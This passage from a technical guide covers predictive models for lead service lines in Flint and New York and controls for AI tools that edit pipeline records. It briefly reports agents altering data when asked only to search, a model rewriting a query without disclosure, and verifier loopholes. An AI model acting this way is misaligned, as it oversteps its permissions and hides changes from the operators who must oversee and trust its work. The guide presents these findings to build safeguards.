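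The fall from 70% to 15% overstates the model's value. In 2017 crews worked where lead was most common, so fewer lead lines remained there in 2018. Abernethy and colleagues also acknowledge that their model had less influence on which lines the city replaced than on which homes it inspected by hydrovac. The ward figures are better evidence because they compare digs by the same program in the same months. The model predicted that about 80% of digs in the Fifth Ward would find lead, but only 4% of AECOM's digs were there. But city records and the age of the houses also suggested that lead was common there, so a simple map could have prevented much of the wasted digging.

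The city had reasons for its approach. Weaver said residents complained when crews dug at a neighbor's house but not their own, and the project manager said people would not trust a computer model. In mid-2018, crews also found lead in some lines that had looked like copper when viewed through the small hydrovac holes. Weaver then switched to full excavation, which was more reliable but slower. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which represented a community group suing the city, argued that removing lead quickly had to come first. Every resident did need an answer eventually, but digging first where lead was likely would have reduced exposure sooner.

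In March 2019 the parties agreed to prioritize about 4,000 homes that the model rated likely to have hazardous lines. By October 2020 the program had excavated at 26,106 homes and found 9,736 hazardous lines, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). Subtracting the earlier totals gives a hit rate of about 29% since December 2018, roughly double the 2018 rate, although the sources may have counted digs differently.

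The 2020 order also settled whether the city could skip 180 homes in two newer neighborhoods. The city argued that digging there would be futile because its records showed recent construction. The court found that the files showed what contractors had planned to install, and that a city spreadsheet listed some materials as "assumed". The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 homes, and three of eight earlier digs there had found one. Elsewhere in Flint, crews had dug at 100 homes built in 2000 or later and found lead at two.

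The settlement accepted only excavation as proof of a line's material. The court ordered the city to dig and held that likelihood affected only which lines it dug up first. This is a sensible rule for any AI prediction about a dangerous asset when the operator intends to check every such asset.

The work took nearly six more years. A judge found the city in contempt in March 2024 for missing deadlines, and the state then took over, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. State of Michigan (2026) reported that the program found roughly 500 more lead lines around the time the state finished in July 2025. Crews inspected the last line at the end of July 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) gives the final count as 31,930 addresses excavated, with 11,600 lines replaced, 18,950 found to be copper, and 1,380 cut and capped.

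These totals allow a rough check of two predictions. In 2016 the researchers estimated that Flint would need 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. That was much too high, although their range allowed for uncertainty about the city's many empty homes. In late 2018 Schwartz estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 hazardous lines remained. Crews replaced about 3,800 after that, so his estimate was about right if most of the 1,380 capped lines were also hazardous. Michigan Public describes the capped lines as lead, but the City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* doesn't give their material.

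### Predicted materials in official inventories

The federal Lead and Copper Rule Revisions required US water systems to publish an inventory of their service lines by October 2024. A system that didn't know a line's material could use a statistical or predictive model instead of digging. The US Environmental Protection Agency does not favor any one way of identifying lead lines, according to its two-page guide to predictive models (EPA, 2025).

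Under New York's guidance on the revisions, a model's output typically needs physical verification, though the state may accept some results without it. A water system that uses a model must give the state information such as a confidence interval and its plan for checking lines at random, and the state can change the number of checks based on the results. Water systems should check the current federal rule for how to label a predicted material and how many lines to inspect, because guidance written for the 2024 inventories may be out of date.

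New York publishes the method used to classify the line at each address, so Sohail could compare lines classified by a model with lines that crews had inspected. Of the 153 localities that had used a model for at least 100 addresses, 75 recorded the same material for all of those addresses. In 68 of the 75, crews had found essentially no lead or had inspected too few lines to test the result. In the other seven, crews had found lead in at least 1% of the lines they inspected. Five of the seven are the boroughs of New York City. The result in Troy, one of the other two, could be due to chance.

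New York City recorded all 43,215 of its model-classified addresses as "Known Other", a label for non-lead lines of unspecified material. The buildings at these addresses are newer than average, which explains about a third of the difference from the city's other results. After allowing for age, Sohail estimates that roughly 1,150 to 1,450 of the lines are lead. The estimate relies on inspections at other addresses, so only digging could confirm it. The city may also have used the model only for lines it was confident about, or a reporting step may have removed the uncertainty.

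Predictions for one pipe also get recorded for another. In June 2025 New York City's inventory had model results only for the customer's side of each line. By August 2026 it listed the same material for the public side, a separate pipe with a different owner, as for the customer's side at every address. A utility can prevent this by keeping a separate entry for each pipe, with separate fields for the predicted material, its probability, the method and any inspection result. An entry that reads "predicted copper, 97%, not inspected" is much harder to mistake for a measurement than one that reads "copper".

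### Choosing where to dig

A utility should dig where its model gives the highest probability of lead if it wants to remove lead quickly, and where the model is uncertain if it wants to improve the model. In the Flint simulation, the best inspection method favored homes where the model was uncertain, and the most informative homes had a hazard probability of around 70%. Inspecting only the homes most likely to have hazardous lines found more of those lines per inspection but improved the model less.

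Neither approach will find errors in confident predictions that a home has no lead. If a model gives a home a 1% chance of having lead, the home is neither a likely find nor an uncertain case, so crews may never dig there. The utility therefore needs to dig at some randomly chosen homes where the predicted chance of lead is low.

The table shows how a utility with 10,000 unchecked homes might use 600 digs. All the numbers are invented.

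| Model's prediction | Homes | Lead lines expected | Digs | How the utility chooses them | Lead lines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly copper | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 300 | At random | 12 (4%) |
| Uncertain | 2,500 | 1,250 (50%) | 250 | Closest to even odds | 130 (52%) |
| Almost certainly lead | 1,500 | 1,425 (95%) | 50 | At random | 47 (94%) |

The most important result is in the first row, where the model predicted about three lead lines in 300 digs and crews found 12. A difference that large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the share with lead is about 2% to 7%, or roughly 120 to 420 of the 6,000 "copper" homes. If the utility had spent all 600 digs on uncertain homes, it would still expect only 60 of the "copper" homes to have lead.

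The utility should next look for what the 12 homes have in common, such as a street or a builder, and dig at more homes like them. If crews had found no lead in the 300 digs, the utility could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 60 of the 6,000 homes had it.

The 130 lead lines in the second row can't be scaled up in the same way, because the utility picked homes where the line material was uncertain. To use such digs in a citywide estimate, it has to choose the homes by lottery and record each one's chance of selection. A home with a 1 in 20 chance then counts as 20 homes, and one with a 1 in 2 chance counts as two.

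Crews also shouldn't check an easier home nearby in place of one they can't reach. Homes with paved yards or unwilling owners may have different pipes, so the utility should report the homes crews couldn't reach as unchecked.

Gas operators can use the same approach to check values that an AI tool has extracted from old drawings. Random digs on a high-pressure line are expensive, but measuring the wall adds little cost when a crew has already exposed the pipe. Operators should take this measurement even where the records look sound, and should also dig at a few sites chosen at random from the tool's highest-confidence values. The inspector should write down the measurement before seeing the recorded value. Where a document points to a particular place, as the 1988 work order does on segment 114, the operator should dig there instead of relying on a random sample to include it.

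## Controlling changes to the records and to the tool

A wrong entry in the GIS is more dangerous than a wrong answer, because it reaches every later user and program, and later AI searches can cite it as evidence.

*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of the harm that damaged records can do. It tested AI agents that store notes for later use. When researchers damaged the stored entries, the average scores of six models fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. Outdated entries did the most harm to every model. The scores came from an automatic stand-in for correctness, so the fact that they fell matters more than the exact amounts.

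A tool that only searches should have no write permission. Telling it not to change anything isn't enough, because agents sometimes make changes when asked only for information. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 465 such tasks with one agent and 2 of 466 with another.

### From proposal to approved change

An operator that wants help with updates can let the tool propose changes but not make them. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes such a system for maintenance work orders. The software never alters the original files, and it marks each fact it extracts as proposed, verified or rejected. AI assistants can use 13 functions, and only one of them can write, by creating a proposal. Raj tested the system on 400 computer-generated work orders, so the design is more useful to an operator than the accuracy figures.

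For infrastructure records, an update can follow five steps:

1. The AI tool writes its proposal to a separate area, which calculations and ordinary searches don't use.
2. It attaches the old value, the new value, an image of the source page and the exact words that support the change.
3. Automatic rules test the change on a copy of the database.
4. An authorized person who did not prepare the proposal opens the source page, then approves, corrects or rejects the change.
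5. The system makes exactly the change that the person approved and records it in a log that nobody can edit. To reverse a change, it adds a new entry restoring the old value, so the log shows both.

If someone else edits the record while the proposal is waiting, the old value in the proposal will no longer match the record. The system should then send the proposal back for another review instead of overwriting the newer edit.

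Two features of Raj's system would be risky for pressure limits. Reviewers can approve all facts above a chosen confidence score at once, and the score rises when the language model agrees with the extraction rules. If a page is wrong and both read it the same way, the error could qualify for bulk approval. The system also uses unverified facts when it ranks likely causes of a failure, giving them less weight than verified ones. That is reasonable for troubleshooting, but a pressure calculation should not use an unverified wall thickness at all.

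The automatic rules have to check that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found that the programs that grade AI agents on two benchmarks were much better at the first check. In six AppWorld tasks, the grading program accepted a run that had created a duplicate record, such as a second payment request to the same person. A rule that counted new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. On WorkArena, when the program checked only after the form was submitted, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich designed these errors after reading the programs' code, so the results show which errors the programs can miss but not how often agents make them.

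An operator can close both gaps by comparing the whole database copy before and after the change. The database software should produce this comparison, and the operator should not rely on the model's description of what its command will do. *MongoBench* (2026) reports that all four models tested misjudged which records some database queries would match. One model also rewrote a query before passing it to the database for checking and did not disclose the change. The approver should therefore see the database's own list of affected records, and the system should run the same command that produced the list.

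The table shows a proposal to correct the wall thickness of segment 114. It assumes that the segment is a mile long and that the GIS lists the 1956 thickness throughout. The proposal number, positions and dates are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | No. 482, 3 November 2026, tool version 7 |
| Location | Segment 114, from 3,120 to 3,160 feet along the line |
| Old value | 0.375 inch, documented, 1956 as-built drawing |
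| Proposed value | 0.250 inch, documented, extracted by AI |
| True of the pipe since | 1988 |
| Evidence | 1988 work order, page 2, with page image and quoted words |
| Conflicting evidence | The 1956 drawing, which predates the replacement |
| Automatic checks | One GIS entry becomes three; their lengths add up to 5,280 feet; no other property changes |
| Effect | Design pressure of the replaced section falls from 656 to 438 psi |
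| Review | A second engineer found the same value without seeing the proposal |
| Decision | The engineer responsible for pressure limits approved it on 4 November and requested a measurement at the next dig |
| To reverse | Restore the single entry of 0.375 inch from log entry 9,106 |

The log needs both dates, because the pipe has had a thinner wall since 1988 but the database has shown it only since November 2026. An investigator can then work out what an engineer would have seen on any given day.

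Some proposals are too urgent to wait in a queue. This one suggests that the line's pressure limit may be too high, so the system should alert the responsible engineer immediately. The engineer can lower the pressure as a precaution while someone checks the work order.

### Keeping the labels on inferred values

Suppose the 1988 work order gave the new pipe's thickness but not its grade. An AI tool might fill in 42,000 psi, the yield strength of the adjoining pipe, which gives a design pressure of 438 psi. The federal default of 24,000 psi for steel of unknown strength gives 250 psi. Anyone using the 438 psi figure needs to know that the tool guessed the yield strength.

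Each value should have a label saying whether it was measured, documented, assumed or inferred by AI. A second field should show how the value got into the database, because AI can misread a documented value when extracting it. A calculated value should take the weakest label among its inputs, so a pressure limit based on an assumed strength is also labeled as assumed.

Labels such as "assumed" often disappear when someone copies data into a spreadsheet and drops a column. The receiving system should reject any value without a label, and the operator should count the labels before and after each transfer. If 1,200 values were labeled "assumed" before the transfer and only 1,150 are afterwards, 50 assumed values may now look like facts. PG&E could produce no evidence that it made any checks when it moved its pipeline data to the GIS. Printed reports should show the label beside the number,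 as in "42,000 psi (assumed)".

US pipeline rules already require this kind of explanation for one property, class location, which measures how built-up the area around a gas transmission segment is. Operators must keep records that show each segment's current class location and how they determined it, according to eCFR's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline*. An operator could apply the same rule to wall thickness, strength and seam type.

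AI summaries should be kept separate from source documents, for example in an index that searches for evidence exclude. This is harder when an engineer pastes a summary into a report, because the report then becomes a record. The pasted text should keep its label as an AI summary and its links to the original pages. The operator can test the separation by putting a false summary in a test copy of the archive and checking that the tool never cites it as evidence. Text planted in a document can also mislead the tool, so the tool should treat what it reads as data and never as instructions.

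### How accurately models fill databases

A database can easily reject a wall thickness that isn't a number, but it will accept 0.375 inch for pipe that is really 0.250 inch. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models for both correct format and correct values. Most of their output from text documents had the required format, but the best model got only 83.0% of the individual values exactly right.

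Models can also fail more obviously on long forms. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus on 35 documents, and none of them produced output in a valid format for a financial form with 369 fields. An operator can avoid much of this problem by extracting a few fields at a time. *ExtractBench* also scores missing values separately from invented ones, which is worth copying because an invented value can do more harm than a blank.

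Linking values correctly is often harder than reading them. *Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models built databases from 203 long documents that AI had written from known data. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 84.9% for entries describing individual things, such as companies, but 63.2% for the links between entries, even when it was given the correct entries. GPT-5.4 did best on links, with 72.3%. Models also broke rules about which links could exist together. In a pipeline database, a wrong link could attach a correct pressure test to the wrong segment.

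Snam, which runs Italy's main gas transmission network, found a similar pattern in its own records. It has about 11,000 plants that regulate and measure gas, and staff enter their details by hand. *Case Study* (Bailo, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that extracts these details from the plants' documents and diagrams. It extracted design data with 91% accuracy and identified 93% of components, but was only about 80% accurate at working out how they fit together into sections and lines. At this accuracy, the system could save staff typing, but they would still have to check its entries.

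### What else changes when a model edits a document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens when a model edits the same document many times. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work. In each task, the model made a change and then had to reverse it. For example, it split a financial ledger into categories and then merged them again. A model that made no errors would return the original document.

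After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content. GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.3% after two edits to 71.5% after 20. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, so someone who spot-checked a few edits could easily have found nothing wrong. The stronger models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, and alterations are also harder to notice.

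Longer documents made the damage worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Its average score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% when the researchers removed irrelevant files. An operator should therefore give the model only the records that an edit needs, and have it propose a new value for one field instead of rewriting the document.

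Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test and says that real systems can reduce the damage by checking each step. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored only 14.7% on the same test, and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months later. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how a current tool will perform, but the test is worth repeating with an operator's own documents.

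More recent products still make changes that nobody requested. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, September 2026) reports results for three AI products that edited spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. An automatic checker looked for the requested edit and for changes to content that should have stayed the same. The table gives the rates for two of the products, Codex and WorkBuddy.

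| Product and tasks | Outputs with the requested edit fully right | Of these, outputs that failed because of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, easy tasks | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Codex, medium tasks | 49 | 5 (10%) |
| WorkBuddy, medium tasks | 45 | 8 (18%) |

All eight of Codex's failures on easy tasks happened because a hidden worksheet became visible. That may be harmless, but other changes were more serious. WorkBuddy reportedly replaced a formula with a fixed number that was correct at the time. If a tool did this to a pressure limit, the limit would no longer change when someone corrected the wall thickness. In another task, WorkBuddy updated a payment deadline but dropped a condition that still applied.

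None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which involved linked changes across three files. A single failed check failed the whole task, and the checker may have rejected some acceptable edits, so the files may still have been useful. But an operator shouldn't let a tool update a drawing list, a GIS and a procedure together without checking each record.

Operators should use ordinary software to compare the old and new versions of a record field by field. Laban and colleagues found that general comparison methods, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge, often missed small changes in meaning.

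### Treating the tool as a controlled item

An AI tool can start giving different answers even if nobody has changed the records. The operator should give a version number to each combination of language model, embedding model, OCR software, prompt, search settings and index, and store that number with every answer. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract should require the vendor to give notice before any change and provide access to the old version for comparison.

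Even a small change to a model's instructions can affect how much it edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) asked models to fix small errors in 400 short programs. Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced unnecessary changes by about a third on average. The newest models did not consistently make fewer unnecessary changes than the ones they replaced. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix an error that needed a one-line change.

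The operator should rerun the same tests after every change. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) recommends checking whether an update fixes the tasks it was meant to fix, follows any new rules and leaves other abilities intact. It also links each decision to the exact version of the test, because editing the test can change the score.

An overall score can hide new errors. Suppose that the old version of a tool gets 9 of 300 test questions wrong. The new version corrects 8 of those but gets 5 others wrong:

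9 − 8 + 5 = 6 errors

Suppose an update improves the tool's total test score, but the tool now fails five questions that it used to answer correctly. If one of them is about a pressure limit, the operator should keep the old version until someone has found the cause. The operator should run each question several times and, after building a new index, also count the documents in it, in case some files did not load.

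### Monitoring errors and switching the tool off

Tests before release can't cover every question, so someone should check a random sample of real answers each week. Suppose an operator accepts an error rate of 1%, checks 100 answers a week and pauses the tool if it finds five or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the operator would pause the tool by chance about once in five or six years. If the rate rose to 5%, the operator would pause the tool in about two weeks on average. A rise to 2% would take about 20 weeks on average to trigger a pause, so the operator should also watch the running total. Over 12 weeks, the samples would contain about 24 errors at a 2% rate, compared with 12 at 1%.

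Some events should lead to an immediate pause, whatever the average:

- the tool changes a record without approval
- a wrong answer reaches a crew or a pressure calculation
- inferred values lose their labels
- the vendor changes the model without notice.

The operator should name the people who can switch the tool off at any hour. They should be able to stop the tool from updating records while leaving search running, because a fault in one doesn't always affect the other. Staff also need to keep the old search method working and practice using it, or they may be reluctant to switch off a tool they can't work without.

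### Tracing everyone who relied on a wrong answer

If an engineer discovers in 2027 that the tool has been wrongly reporting a 0.375-inch wall for all of segment 114, the operator has to find everyone who used that answer. It can do so only if the tool has logged each question and answer, with the user, the time, the tool version and the documents retrieved. Each answer also needs a number that stays with it in any work package, calculation or database entry.

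To find the people affected, the operator should look up every answer about segment 114 and run those questions again. Searching for answers that cited the 1988 work order would miss the wrong ones, because the tool had overlooked that work order when it produced them. If the cause was a more general fault, such as a bad OCR update, the operator should look up every answer from that version that used the affected pages.

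The operator should next follow the answer numbers into other documents. It should first call crews who are working on the pipe or about to dig, then the engineers responsible for the pipe's pressure limit. It should also tell everyone else who opened the answer, since some may have copied the number by hand or mentioned it to a colleague. The operator should ask each of them what they used the answer for and treat anyone who hasn't replied as an open case.

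Correcting the GIS won't correct the calculations that used the old value, or the copies that contractors hold. Someone has to redo those calculations and send contractors the new value. The wrong answer should stay in the log, marked as wrong, so that investigators can see what people relied on.

### What nuclear configuration management offers

Nuclear plants already control changes through configuration management, which aims to keep the design requirements, the physical plant and the documents in agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in 2003 that configuration errors could have caused an average of 25% of the events in its incident reporting system.

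DOE's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard for the US Department of Energy's own nuclear sites, divides configuration management into design control, work control, change control, document control and assessments. Its change process includes a written proposal, technical review, independent verification, approval and testing afterwards, which is similar to the process for an AI update. The standard also suggests including software that is critical to a safety system. A search tool might not qualify, but a tool that supplies values for pressure limits should be controlled in the same way. NIRMA (2007), an industry standard from the Nuclear Information and Records Management Association, allows plants to match the amount of control to the importance of the item.

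Gas operators have a similar process to build on. In 2022 PHMSA added management of change to its rules for gas transmission lines, partly in response to San Bruno. Guidance from the American Gas Association (AGA, 2026) gives mapping processes that record physical changes as an example of a current practice that operators may be able to use.

Change-control systems need some adapting for AI. At a nuclear plant, a change usually starts with a plan to alter the plant, whereas a correction proposed by an AI tool may reveal that someone altered a pipe decades ago. Correcting the record makes it match the pipe, but the pipe may still be too thin for its pressure limit. The process therefore has to notify both the records staff and the engineer responsible for that limit.

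Plants also commonly have a shorter process for replacing a part with an equivalent one. A new version of a language model shouldn't qualify for it, even if the vendor describes it as a direct replacement, because the model's behavior can change in ways that aren't listed in any specification.

An AI tool could propose 2,000 corrections in a day. At ten minutes each, one engineer would need more than eight working weeks to review them. The operator should limit the tool to as many proposals as its reviewers can handle, and start with the properties that affect pressure limits.
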